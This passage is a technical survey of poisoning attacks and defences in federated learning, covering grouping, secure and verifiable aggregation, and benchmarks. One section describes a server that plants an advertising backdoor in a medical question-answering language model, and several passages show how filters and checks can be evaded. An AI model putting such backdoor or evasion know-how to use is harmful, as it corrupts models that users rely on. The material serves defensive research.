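The simulations had 40 devices, six of them malicious, and each held images of only one class. With two random groups of 20, one group would be free of attackers in only about 2 per cent of rounds. With five random groups of eight, an average of about 1.2 groups would be clean. If the server identifies all six attackers, it can put them in one group of 20 and keep the other clean. This fits the results, in which random grouping worked best with five groups and the reputation method worked best with two. Training time was the same in both cases, so using fewer slots left time for more rounds.

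On CIFAR-10, the reputation method improved accuracy over random grouping by 6 to 7 per cent under sign flipping, random noise and label flipping. It also reached the same accuracy in less than half the rounds. On handwritten digits, it gained about 4.5 per cent under sign flipping and less under the other two attacks, which the server took longer to detect.

The server needs the number of attackers because it labels that many devices as malicious. It also relies on each device to report the length of its own gradient, which is used in the reputation score, because the server cannot measure individual lengths from a sum. Yao and colleagues argue that reputations will eventually expose every attacker, but this assumes that the server rejects groups with attackers more often than groups without them. That may not hold for an attacker who stays within the normal spread of honest updates.

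### Checking updates that the server cannot see

Secure aggregation is designed to hide individual updates from the server. In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. The masks cancel in the total, but each masked update looks random to the server, so a masked −19 looks no more suspicious than a masked 1. Some schemes can also recover the total when clients drop out, but *Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* (2026) points out that they do not prevent poisoned contributions from corrupting the total.

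The server can still apply defences that need only the sum, such as clipping the aggregate, adding noise to it or applying only its largest entries. These defences limit some attacks, but clipping has no effect if client 10 turns the average from 1 to −1, because the aggregate keeps its usual length. The server could also sum updates in groups, as in the radio systems, though a sum over five clients reveals more about each of them than a sum over 50.

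*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) presents a way to check each hidden update before adding it. It uses secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that reveal nothing until enough of them are combined. Suppose two clients hold the numbers 1 and 2. The first picks a random line with height 1 at $x=0$, such as $1+3x$, and the second picks $2+5x$. One helper receives the heights at $x=1$, which are 4 and 7, and another receives the heights at $x=2$, which are 7 and 12. Neither helper can work out the secrets, because one point does not determine a line. But if each helper adds its two shares, they get 11 and 19, and the line with those heights at $x=1$ and $x=2$ has height 3 at $x=0$, the sum of the secrets.

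In EIFFeL, the clients act as one another's helpers. The server publishes a test, such as a limit on an update's norm. Each client sends every other client a share of its update and a share of a proof that the update passes. The clients turn their shares of the proof into short summaries, from which the server learns only whether the update passed. Each client then adds up its shares of the accepted updates, and the server reconstructs the total from these sums. The scheme ties each client to a single vector, so an attacker can't submit one update for the test and another for the sum.

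Malicious helpers may send false summaries, so the server uses an error-correcting code to recover the correct ones. This works only if fewer than about a third of the clients are malicious, or at most 32 in 100. The system also removes bad updates, whereas an earlier system, RoFL, could only detect them and abandon the round, so one attacker could stop training.

Roy Chowdhury and colleagues tested the system against seven attacks, using 100 clients, of which up to ten were malicious. To save time, they first compressed each update to between 1,000 and 10,000 numbers.

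| Task | Numbers per compressed update | Seconds per round | Megabytes per client per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,000 | 2.4 | 13.3 |
| Pictures of clothing | 5,000 | 10.7 | 65.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 20.5 | 132 |

On images of digits and clothing, the tests worked about as well on hidden updates as on visible ones. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was about 7 per cent lower because the compression reduced 273,000 parameters to 10,000 numbers. The overhead grows in proportion to the length of the update, so without compression each client would transfer about 3.6 gigabytes per round. It also grows with the square of the number of clients if the share of attackers stays the same. This makes the system hard to use for large models or thousands of phones.

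EIFFeL can run only tests that judge an update by itself or against public information, such as a gradient computed from clean public data. It can't run Krum or the median, which compare clients with one another. An earlier system, BREA, can run MultiKrum on hidden updates, but it reveals the distances between them and took 18.5 times as long as EIFFeL with 250 clients. EIFFeL also assumes that every honest update passes the test, which may not hold when clients have very different data. It protects privacy even from a malicious server, but it relies on the server to apply the test properly, so it doesn't stop a server that wants to corrupt the model.

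### Partial sums from edge servers

In a hierarchical federation, devices send their updates to a nearby edge server, which combines them and passes the result to a central cloud server. *Security Assessment of Hierarchical Federated Deep Learning* (2024) describes trees with several such levels, each of which may combine updates many times before passing anything up. The cloud server receives one model per edge server, and that model may already contain a bias built up over several local rounds.

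Even if every edge server is honest and filters its devices' updates, the attackers' location matters as much as their number. Suppose ten edge servers each take the median of updates from ten devices, and the cloud takes the median of the results. If half the devices at half the edge servers are malicious, the median's guarantee fails at both levels, so 25 attackers among the 100 devices are enough. With a single median over all the devices, the guarantee would fail only with 50 attackers. Attackers who compromise devices in the same few neighbourhoods could gain this advantage without planning it.

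*SHFL* (Tavallaie, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence against bad devices. Each edge server excludes the devices whose models are furthest from the current global model and chooses at random among the rest. The cloud then gives less weight to edge models that are far from the global model or that draw on little data. In one simulation, devices held different data, and ten of the 100 trained the model to make more mistakes. The paper reports each method's accuracy in its best round out of 100, which overstates how well all the methods perform. On handwritten digits, SHFL reached 76 per cent, compared with 38 per cent for MultiKrum and 92 per cent for plain averaging without an attack. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 49, 31 and 50 per cent.

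Tavallaie and colleagues describe an edge server that ranks the devices, then has the chosen ones train. Unless the server also checks the new models, a device could send a harmless model for the ranking and a harmful one afterwards.

SHFL does not cover bad edge servers, which can replace the contributions of all their devices. Its cloud-level weighting would reduce the influence of an edge server that sent a wildly different model, but it could increase the influence of one whose model stayed close to the global model. Suppose one of ten edge servers returns a model that moved only a tenth as far from the global model as the others, and all report the same amount of data. With the settings that Tavallaie and colleagues used against their strongest attack, the formula gives that edge server 91 per cent of the total weight, and training almost stops. An edge server could also exaggerate how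 much data its devices hold, which the cloud cannot check.

*Information-Theoretically Secure Aggregation for Lightweight Federated Learning* does more to guard against bad edge servers. Its edge servers hold shares of the sums and check that the shares are consistent with one another before the cloud decodes the result. An edge server that altered its share should therefore be easier to catch than in SHFL, where no other machine can recompute an edge server's result.

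### Two factors and their product

A filter can also miss an attack when it receives every client's contribution but checks the parts of each one separately. Large language models have so many parameters that sending full updates is often impractical. With low-rank adaptation (LoRA), each client instead trains two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is the change to one of the model's large weight matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, $A$ and $B$ with a width of 8 together contain about 66,000 numbers, while their product contains almost 17 million.

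In *Low Rank Comes with Low Security*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied federated systems that check and average the two factors separately. They found that both factors can look normal even when their product, which is what changes the model, is harmful. Factors that look alike can have opposite products. For example, the row (1, −1) times the column (1, −1) gives 2, but the same row times the column (−1, 1) gives −2, although the two columns contain the same numbers and have the same length. In tests on language models, three existing detectors caught at most 1.2 per cent of the malicious contributions.

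Their main remedy is to check the product as well, which they warn would lose some of the efficiency gained by using thin matrices. Simple checks may add little computation, however. For example, the length of the product depends only on $A^TA$ and $BB^T$, which are 8 by 8 matrices in the example above, so the server can compute it without writing out all 17 million numbers.

The same principle applies to sums, rankings and factors: a filter has to check the object that the server will apply, or something that fixes what that object will be. By this standard, checking each client's own product is not quite enough if the server still averages the factors separately. With $n$ clients, the change it applies is

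$$\bar A \bar B = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} A_i B_j$$

With ten clients, this sum has 100 terms, and only ten multiply a client's $A$ by its own $B$. The other 90 combine one client's $A$ with another client's $B$, and no check on individual clients covers them. The server could check $\bar A\bar B$ itself, but that would not show which client caused a problem. It could also filter the clients' own products and average those that pass, but the average usually could not be split into two matrices as thin as the originals, so the server would have to send more data back to the clients.

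## Dishonest aggregators and proofs of correct aggregation

Filters on client updates can't help if the machine that runs them falsifies the result. It can skip the filter, or run it properly and then change the output. In the simplest case, the server adds an error vector $e$ to the correct sum:

$$S' = \sum_i g_i + e$$

When all ten clients send 1, the correct sum is 10. If the server adds $e=-20$, it reports −10 and the average becomes −1, although every client's update was honest. A single malicious client would have to send −19 to have the same effect. A filter could catch that update, but no filter checks what the server adds.

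### A backdoor added just before release

In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues studied a server that plants advertisements in a question-answering model. The clients jointly train a language model on private medical, mental health or legal texts. A cloud company runs the server and may be colluding with an advertiser. The finished model answers ordinary questions normally, but when a user describes an illness and asks for a clinic, it gives a plausible answer that recommends the advertiser's clinic.

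The server has none of the clients' data but knows its general subject. It distributes models and averages updates as the protocol requires, keeps a copy of the updates, and tampers only with the final model. Zhu and colleagues chose to tamper at the end because honest training in later rounds would probably weaken a backdoor planted earlier.

To keep the model's answers good, the server needs training examples that resemble the clients' data. Zhu and colleagues showed this with a model of eight billion parameters, four clients and medical questions. The server trained the final model on 200 examples, a tenth of which contained the trigger and the advertisement. A second language model scored the answers out of 10.

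| Source of the server's examples | Score on ordinary questions | Score on questions with the trigger | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 7.69 | – | – |
| Written by a language model | 4.67 | 4.24 | 93 |
| Public medical dataset | 5.75 | 5.35 | 32 |
| Clients' own data | 7.47 | 6.13 | 95 |

The bottom row is a reference case, since the server is not supposed to have that data. The actual attack approximates the data with text recovered from the clients' gradients. Zhu and colleagues report nearly 100 per cent success with negligible loss of quality on ordinary questions, and recovering text from 5 to 20 per cent of the gradients was enough. But the advertisements may be easier to notice than the researchers suggest, since even with real client data the score fell from 7.69 to 6.13 when the trigger was present.

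Secure aggregation should make text harder to recover, because the server would see only sums of gradients, but it wouldn't stop the server from changing the final model. Clients could detect that change if they could compare the released model with the average of their updates. They can't do this if the company keeps the model on its own machines and only answers questions online.

### Checking a sum without seeing its parts

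Verifiable aggregation lets clients check the server's arithmetic without seeing one another's updates. It typically works as follows:

1. Each client commits to its update by producing a value that hides the update but ties the client to it.
2. The server adds up the updates and returns the sum with a proof.
3. The clients check the proof against the commitments and reject the round if the check fails.

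The Pedersen commitment, a widely used type, has the form $c = mG + oH$, where $m$ is the hidden value, $o$ is a random number, and $G$ and $H$ are public elements of a mathematical group. Adding commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their hidden values. If ten clients each commit to 1, the total is a commitment to 10, and a dishonest aggregator could pass it off as a commitment to −10 only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

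Doing this for every parameter of a large model takes a lot of computation. A cheaper check uses a random vector $V$ to reduce each update to a single number, relying on the fact that

$$V\cdot \sum_i g_i = \sum_i V\cdot g_i$$

Suppose the ten clients train a model with two parameters, each sends (1, 2), and $V$ is (4, 7). Each client reports $4 + 14 = 18$, for a total of 180. The correct sum, (10, 20), also gives 180. If the server adds the error (−20, 0), it returns (−10, 20). This gives 100 instead of 180, so the clients reject it.

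An error $e$ passes only if $V\cdot e = 0$. If the server must choose $e$ before anyone draws $V$, and the arithmetic is modulo a prime $q$, this happens with probability $1/q$. But a server that already knows $V$ can add the error (−21, 12) and return (−11, 32). This still gives 180, but the average for the first parameter is now −1.1 instead of 1.

### From VerifyNet to systems without shared secrets

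VerifyNet (2019) was one of the first systems to let clients verify the aggregate. *Towards Verifiable Federated Learning* (Zhang and Yu, 2022) explains that its clients check the server's proof with a homomorphic hash, a kind of fingerprint compatible with addition. A trusted third party has to create and distribute the keys before training. The hash also requires a slow operation for each entry of the gradient, so the computation grows with the size of the model. VeriFL (2020) reduced communication by having clients commit to a hash of the gradient instead of the gradient itself. VERSA (2021) replaced the third party with a public key infrastructure, which links each participant to a public key, and based the check on pseudorandom numbers, which take little computation.

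Liao, Li and Wang (2026), in *EIFL*, point out that VERSA's clients all share a secret vector. If it leaks, the server may be able to forge a result, as with (−21, 12) above. In their system, clients generate $V$ from a hash of the result the server sends them. The clients have no vector to keep secret, and the server can't tailor an error to $V$ in advance, because changing the result also changes $V$. The server could still try false results until one passed, but that would take about $q$ attempts, so $q$ has to be large. Liao and colleagues instead base their security proof on the much bigger task of searching every possible vector.

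*Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues, 2025) uses signatures instead. Each client signs its update with its own key, and the server adds up the signatures along with the updates. The combined signature is valid only for the sum of the signed updates, so it won't match the result if the server adds an error. The server can't sign the error itself, because the clients check the result against a public list of keys. A trusted party has to set up the system but can then go offline.

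Both systems are fast. For a model with a million parameters, Bottoni and colleagues measured 2.8 seconds for a client to sign its update and 10 milliseconds to verify the result. In EIFL, with 100 clients and 100,000 parameters, verification took about 0.12 of the 8.8 seconds that each client spent computing per round. It also added about 8 kilobytes of data per client, regardless of the model's size. These times exclude training, and Bottoni and colleagues' times also exclude secure aggregation, so they don't show which system is faster.

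The cryptography works with whole numbers, so clients have to round their updates. In tests by Bottoni and colleagues, rounding to two decimal places reduced accuracy on the CIFAR images from 79 to 10 per cent, while rounding to four made no noticeable difference.

Both systems check the sum over the clients that remain active in the round, so a server could presumably exclude an honest client and still pass the check by reporting that the client had dropped out.

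### Sums shared among three servers

Another approach divides the server's work among three organisations. *Harnessing Sparsification in Federated Learning* (Xu, Zheng and Hua, 2025) does this with a system called Clover, which splits each number into three shares that add up to it and gives each server two of them. Suppose the sum is 10 and the shares are 4, 9 and −3. Server A holds 4 and 9, server B holds 9 and −3, and server C holds −3 and 4. To reconstruct the sum, C needs the 9 from A. If A sends −11 instead, C gets −10, but B has its own copy of the 9 and still gets 10. The servers compare hashes of their new models each round and stop if the hashes differ.

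This works only if at most one of the three servers is malicious, and that server can still halt training. Checking the servers' work made each round up to 3.7 times as long. On CIFAR-10, with a network of 11 million parameters, the servers took about 11 minutes instead of three, while the clients sent almost no extra data.

Clover's servers also add random noise to the sum to protect privacy. A dishonest server could hide a bias in its noise, so the other servers test whether the noise has the right distribution. The test covers only the overall distribution of the values, not whether the server assigned them to parameters at random. Xu, Zheng and Hua consider any bias that passes the test insignificant, but even a small bias could build up if it pointed in the same direction every round.

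### Correct sums of false inputs

A proof of correct addition doesn't show that the inputs are trustworthy. If client 10 commits to −19 and the other nine commit to 1, the correct sum is −10 and the proof is valid. A dishonest server that colludes with one client can therefore have that client submit the error in its own update instead of falsifying the sum.

In EIFL, such a client could also make a false sum pass verification. In the two-parameter example, it would report −62 instead of 18, which brings the total to 100 and matches the server's false sum of (−10, 20). Liao and colleagues assume that no client helps the server this way, and cite earlier work that found verification infeasible without this assumption.

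A federation may want three separate guarantees: that the sum is correct, that every input obeys a rule, and that the inputs are honest. A rule such as a maximum length limits the damage a dishonest input can do, but an input that obeys the rule may still be dishonest.

*Federated learning with differential privacy and an untrusted aggregator (technical report)* (Liu and Gupta, 2023) describes two systems for phones, Orchard and Aero, that check the length of each update and the server's sum. Each contributing phone encrypts its update and proves that its length is within the limit. The server then adds up the updates and must show the intermediate steps, which the phones check together. In Aero, these steps are many small trees of partial sums, so each phone has little to check.

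For a model with 1.2 million parameters, Orchard required about 14 minutes of computing and 840 megabytes of data from every phone in every round. A few randomly chosen phones did about 214 hours of computing. Aero's evaluation assumed a billion phones, of which 10,000 contribute per round. Most phones needed 15 milliseconds and 3 kilobytes, while those that contributed needed 13 minutes and 234 megabytes. Both systems assume that the server is malicious only occasionally and that attackers control only a small share of the phones.

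*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which the server must also prove that it filtered the updates correctly. The table compares the guarantees and includes EIFFeL, which tests hidden updates but relies on the server to apply the results.

| System | Correct sum | Inputs obey a rule | Honest inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
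| VerifyNet, VeriFL, VERSA | Yes, if clients are honest | No | No |
| Homomorphic authenticators | Yes, for the clients counted as active | No | No |
| EIFL | Yes, if no client helps the server | No | No |
| Clover | Yes, if at most one of three servers is malicious | No | No |
| EIFFeL | No | Yes, if the server applies the test | No |
| Orchard, Aero | Yes | Yes, a length limit | No |
| Lesaignoux and colleagues | Yes, including the filtering | Yes, a test of direction | No |

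TrustFL, a system that Zhang and Yu describe, comes closer to guaranteeing honest inputs. Its clients train inside trusted hardware and declare which rounds they have completed before they know which ones the server will check. This can show that a client trained the model, but the client may still have used false data.

### Proving that a filter ran correctly

Lesaignoux and colleagues assume that up to half the clients are malicious and that the server may falsify any step, including the filter's scores and decisions. They use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Sorting values for a median or comparing clients with one another, as Krum does, would be expensive to prove, so they chose a simpler filter:

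1. Each client scales its vector to length 1. It publishes commitments to the entries and to the original length on a public board that nobody can edit afterwards, and sends the actual values to the server.
2. The server adds up the scaled vectors to get a reference direction, then calculates each vector's cosine similarity with it.
3. The server excludes vectors below a public threshold, restores the others to their original lengths and averages them.
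4. The server publishes proofs of these calculations, which clients or outside auditors can check.

To keep the proofs short, Lesaignoux and colleagues avoid division and square roots. For a scaled vector $w_i$, a reference $\bar w$ and a positive threshold $\tau$, the server proves whether

$$\langle \bar w, w_i\rangle \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \langle \bar w, w_i\rangle^2 \ge \tau^2\,\|\bar w\|^2$$

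This is equivalent to a cosine similarity of at least $\tau$. Without the first condition, a reversed vector would pass, because squaring removes the minus sign.

Auditors take the list of inputs from the public board, so the server can't leave out a client, replace its vector or reuse one from an earlier round. The proofs don't reveal which clients the server excluded, or how many. This makes it harder for attackers to learn how close they can get to the threshold.

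The server, however, sees every update. It could pass the honest ones to a malicious client that submits last, giving that client the full knowledge that the strongest versions of Min-Max and similar attacks require.

Like other cosine checks, the filter ignores length, so a very long vector in the honest direction would pass and dominate the average. An optional proof confirms that the scaled vector has length 1, but the protocol sets no specific limit on the original length. The server could therefore prove that it had followed the rule even when the attack had passed the filter. The experiments covered six attacks, including Min-Max and the small shift from *A Little Is Enough*, but not simple rescaling.

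In these experiments, the models classified handwritten characters, artificial data and the sentiment of tweets, with 10 to 40 per cent of clients malicious. The verifiable filter lost 2.7 percentage points of accuracy on average, compared with training by plain averaging without an attack. FLAegis, an earlier filter by some of the same researchers that is too complex to prove efficiently, lost 1.8. The median lost 2.8 on average but did better than the verifiable filter on two of the three datasets. Krum lost 4.1, even though it was given the number of attackers. Designing the filter for easy verification therefore reduced accuracy only slightly under these attacks, but the results don't show that the filter is more robust than the median.

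Verification adds much more work than in EIFL or the signature system. The table gives estimated times per round.

| Parameters | Clients | Creating the proofs | Checking the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 | 108 seconds | 9 seconds |
| 1 million | 100 | 147 seconds | 86 seconds |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 6 minutes | 84 seconds |
| 1 million | 1,000 | 30 minutes | 14 minutes |

These figures are rough. In a working prototype, the time for the largest proofs grew in proportion to both the number of parameters and the number of clients, but the estimates for creating proofs don't follow that pattern. In the largest case, checking the optional length proofs would add 28 minutes.

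At 30 minutes per round, the proofs alone would take more than ten days over 500 rounds. Lesaignoux and colleagues intend the system for federations of organisations. They argue that delays of minutes to hours may be acceptable in fields such as medical imaging, where collecting and preparing data can take far longer than an aggregation step.

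## Benchmarks and evidence from deployed systems

Proofs that take half an hour per round are hard to justify if real attackers control very few clients. Most published experiments give the attacker at least a fifth of the clients. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) calls such shares unrealistic for production federations and argues that norm clipping, which limits an update's length, protects the model about as well as more elaborate filters. Two of the four researchers worked at Google.

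### What an attacker could afford

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had designed Min-Max and other strong attacks. They and their colleagues at Google gave the following ranges for federations of phones.

| | Realistic range | Earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Clients in the federation | 1,000 to 10 billion | 50 to 100 |
| Clients selected per round | A small fraction | All |
| Clients that alter their updates | Up to 0.01% | 20% to 50% |
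| Clients with poisoned data | Up to 0.1% | 20% to 50% |
| Poisoned examples per client | Up to 100 times an honest client's dataset | About the size of an honest client's dataset |

The ranges come from surveys and discussions among specialists, not from counts of compromised devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues support them with an argument about cost. An attacker who wants to alter updates has to buy phones at about $25 each and break their security, or infect other people's phones and avoid detection. Either way, the attacker needs engineers to keep the malicious code working as the app changes. A team with those skills could make money more directly by stealing logins or committing advertising fraud. Someone with easier access, such as an insider at the app's developer, would probably control the server too.

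At $25 a phone, buying 0.01 per cent of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, and buying a quarter of the billion would cost more than $6 billion. But in a federation of 100,000 phones, an attacker could buy 1 per cent for $25,000. The limits therefore suit a service the size of Gboard much better than a small app.

Shejwalkar and colleagues also leave out fake accounts. They assume that production systems can keep these out, and say that a provider facing millions of them should fix its identity checks before using federated learning at all. Later attack research has not followed them. Xie and colleagues relied on fake clients, and Mouri and colleagues on malware that infects real devices. Past malware cases show that attackers can infect devices unnoticed, but not that anyone has used infected devices to poison a federation.

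### Accuracy with very few attackers

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated three federations. The first had 34,000 clients with handwritten characters, and the server selected 50 of them per round. The second had 1,000 clients with CIFAR-10 images, and the third had 5,000 clients with shopping records. In each of these two, the server selected 25 clients per round. The table shows percentage accuracy under plain averaging.

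| Task | No attack | 0.1% of clients with poisoned data | 0.01% of clients altering updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Shopping records | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The paper's figures for the handwritten characters are inconsistent. Elsewhere it gives a loss of about 2 points instead of 10 for altered updates, and about 5 points instead of 2 for poisoned data. The CIFAR-10 figure is also odd, since 0.01 per cent of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client. The simulation presumably treated the share as a probability.

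With clipping, MultiKrum or the trimmed mean, no attack in the realistic range lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point. Clipping also takes much less computation than MultiKrum, whose computing time grows with the square of the number of clients in a round. Some defences lowered accuracy even without an attack. On CIFAR-10, clipping and the trimmed mean matched plain averaging at 86.6 per cent, but Krum reached only 46.9 per cent and a majority vote on signs 35.1 per cent.

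Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend defending against data poisoning by limiting how many examples each client may use. Their attack worked by giving the client large numbers of mislabelled examples, and it had little effect once the datasets were realistic in size. A data poisoner cannot bypass the limit if the client's software enforces it, because a data poisoner by definition does not alter that software.

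Shejwalkar and colleagues say that under plain averaging, learning stops as soon as the server selects a client that sends an enormous update. But the accuracy in their table is still fairly high, probably because it comes from the best round of each run, which may precede the first attack. An operator who tests the model after every round and keeps the best version could still get that accuracy, but it doesn't show that training can continue under attack.

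Clipping also looked less secure in a longer test of 5,000 rounds, in which 0.1 per cent of clients altered their updates. Accuracy fell by up to 5 points with clipping but did not fall with MultiKrum or the trimmed mean. That share of attackers is ten times what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, but the result fits the evidence that small biases can build up over many rounds.

### How often a round contains an attacker

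Shejwalkar and colleagues credit much of the robustness to random selection. If attackers make up a share $p$ of a large population and the server draws $n$ clients at random, the probability that a round contains at least one attacker is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Attackers in the population | 10 clients per round | 50 clients per round | 5,000 clients per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 39% |
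| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | Almost 100% |
| 10% | 65% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 20% | 89% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

If 0.01 per cent of clients are attackers and each round samples 50 clients, an attacker appears in about one round in 200. A run of 500 rounds contains two or three such rounds on average, and about one run in twelve contains none. The model therefore has plenty of time to become accurate before the first attack.

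Production systems, however, can select up to 5,000 phones per round. At that size and the same attacker share, two rounds in five contain an attacker, and the first usually appears within three rounds. Plain averaging would fail almost immediately against enormous updates. Clipping would work much better, because it limits the size of the attacker's update, which is then averaged with thousands of others. Therefore, only the case for clipping extends to large rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues likewise found that selecting more clients per round made altered updates more damaging under plain averaging but otherwise had no noticeable effect.

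Random selection offers no protection in a federation of hospitals or banks where every member takes part in every round. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue instead that sending altered updates would require a member to break its contract, or an outsider to break into a professionally run system and stay there throughout training. They considered this so unlikely that they did not test it. They did test poisoned data from the organisations' customers or patients. It had no effect, even under plain averaging, whether the poisoners were spread out or concentrated in a few organisations.

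The debate about altered updates has also lost its main example, since Gboard's new system no longer collects updates from phones.

### A benchmark with many attackers

Zhang and colleagues returned to large attacker shares in their 2025 benchmark. The earlier study by Shejwalkar and colleagues had left open how defences compare when attackers are numerous. It tested poisoned data as well as altered updates, and attacker shares of up to 10 per cent, so Zhang and colleagues aren't quite right to object that it looked only at altered updates from a small number of clients.

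The benchmark tested each of 15 attacks against each of 17 defences. It ran every pair on two datasets (handwritten digits and CIFAR-10), with similar and different data across clients, and with two ways of training, which made 2,040 settings in total. The federations had 20 or 50 clients, all of which took part in every round. Attackers made up a fifth of the clients in some tests and almost half (24 of 50) in others.

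The table shows percentage accuracy on handwritten digits, averaged over the untargeted attacks. Clients either sent one gradient per round or trained locally for several passes before sending an update.

| Defence | One gradient, similar data | One gradient, different data | Local training, similar data | Local training, different data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 71.2 | 47.0 | 75.1 | 56.5 |
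| MultiKrum | 70.3 | 46.0 | 65.5 | 47.0 |
| Median | 91.9 | 52.3 | 85.9 | 59.7 |
| DnC | 95.1 | 66.1 | 97.6 | 74.5 |
| SignGuard | 72.2 | 54.7 | 95.5 | 74.2 |
| FoolsGold | 85.1 | 81.1 | 73.4 | 41.5 |
| FLTrust | 95.4 | 88.3 | 93.3 | 90.8 |

When clients held different data, FoolsGold was the second-best defence with single gradients, but with local training it did worse than using no defence. SignGuard was barely better than plain averaging in the first column and among the best in the third. Only FLTrust did well throughout, and it had the advantage of clean server data from the same distribution as the clients' data. MultiKrum did worse than plain averaging in all four columns, although it did better on CIFAR-10.

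The ranking of defences also depended on the attacker's goal. In the CIFAR-10 backdoor tests, attacks succeeded 9 per cent of the time under MultiKrum, 46 per cent under FLTrust and 58 per cent under plain averaging. An operator choosing by the digit table alone would have rejected MultiKrum, the best defence against these backdoors.

The ranking of attacks also differed between datasets. The small-shift attack from *A Little Is Enough* reduced average accuracy on digits from 95 to 58 per cent, but on CIFAR-10 only from 71 to 70. Random noise was one of the weaker attacks on digits and the strongest on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues think the small shift needs adjusting by hand for each dataset. The original formula sets the size of the shift from the numbers of clients and attackers. With 24 attackers among 50 clients, the shift is about 1.4 standard deviations, but with 4 among 20 it is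 only about 0.16. Changing the client count in an experiment can therefore change the strength of each forged update as well as the number of forged updates.

Attacks that hide among honest updates did more damage when clients' data differed. In digit recognition with one gradient per round, the Min-Max attack left average accuracy at 87 per cent when the data were similar and 28 per cent when they differed. Random noise did more damage when the data were similar, leaving accuracy at 58 per cent, compared with 66 per cent when they differed. A benchmark that used only similar data would rank noise as much more dangerous than Min-Max.

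Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of attackers in the digit-recognition test from 5 to 24 of the 50 clients. Krum's accuracy fell by about 35 per cent, while FLTrust's and DnC's fell by about 1 per cent. These figures, like those in the table, are averages over several attacks. They probably understate the danger, because a real attacker would look for the attack that works best against the defence in use.

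### Random selection and uneven clients

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, agree with Shejwalkar and colleagues' main point that laboratory tests exaggerate the risk. Despite its title, the study is also a simulation, with 100 clients, of which the server selected ten at random each round. Between 1 and 10 per cent of the clients were malicious. The six datasets covered images, text and tables, including film reviews, news articles and hospital records. The server used plain averaging without a defence.

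The tests compared an "ideal" federation with a "practical" one. In the ideal federation, clients had similar data, equally fast devices and reliable connections. In the practical one, their data differed, some clients trained less than others, and some lost their connection before reporting their updates.

Several backdoors worked almost every time in the ideal federation but became unreliable in the practical one. On hospital records, an attack based on rare inputs remained effective, while three others, including model replacement, had much less success. On shopping records, a backdoor split among several attackers worked well at one proportion of attackers, but the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs collapsed at that proportion, which an operator would notice. Adding attackers sometimes made a backdoor less successful. Several backdoors still worked well in the practical federation on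 CIFAR-10, film reviews and news articles.

Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker results partly to random selection, which prevents attackers from taking part in every round. But they describe the two federations as differing only in how uneven the clients are, so the comparison is better evidence about uneven clients than about random selection. The study also doesn't test the tiny attacker shares that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, since even one client in 100 is a hundred times their limit for altered updates. Its published results cover only backdoors, although the software also includes untargeted attacks.

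One of its sampling examples makes attacks look rarer than they are. If the server selects a tenth of the clients each round, a particular client has a 0.001 per cent chance of taking part in five given rounds in a row. But an attacker who controls ten of the 100 clients needs only one of them, not always the same one, to be selected each round. The chance of that happening in all five rounds is about 13 per cent.

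Chen and colleagues are more convincing about measurement. They average a backdoor's success over the last tenth of the rounds, and also report how much it fluctuates and what happens to ordinary accuracy. The choice of measure can change the result. Suppose a model reaches 90 per cent accuracy by round 400 of 500, and an attacker then reduces it to 10 per cent for the rest of the run. The best-round measure used by Shejwalkar and colleagues gives 90 per cent, as if the attack had failed, while an average over the last 50 rounds gives 10 per cent. Measuring a backdoor only in the last round can instead overstate an attack by making a brief success look permanent.

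In both the 2025 benchmark and the 2026 study, an attack's success on one dataset was a poor guide to its success on another, and attacks with many settings to adjust were fragile. Model replacement often damaged ordinary accuracy or failed to plant its backdoor in both. Differences between clients' data made untargeted attacks stronger in the benchmark and backdoors less reliable in the 2026 study. These results may not conflict, because the attacks have different goals, and Zhang and colleagues found no clear trend for backdoors.

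Computing time is another practical limit that accuracy figures leave out. Chen and colleagues note that an attacker who needs extra time may miss the deadline for sending an update. In the benchmark, the attack by Fang and colleagues took 97 times as long as normal training. That delay could easily rule out an attack from a phone, though it might not matter to a bank with powerful servers.

### Attacks on working federations

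All three studies rely on simulations, and none reports a poisoning attack on a working federation. Shejwalkar and colleagues explain that the datasets of real federations are proprietary, so researchers have to use public ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues base their estimates of what attackers can do on the cost of hacking phones, and Chen and colleagues use similar reasoning.

The absence of a reported attack in these studies is weak evidence that none has happened. An untargeted attack might lower a model's accuracy from 85 to 80 per cent without anyone noticing, because the provider doesn't know what accuracy the model would have reached without the attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues make this point and add that a competitor could profit from such a small loss. A backdoor that responds only to a secret trigger could be even harder to notice.

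A software vulnerability, such as a flaw that let an outsider run code on the server, would show that someone could alter the aggregate, but not that anyone had. A missing filter differs from a vulnerability because the software may be working as its developers intended.

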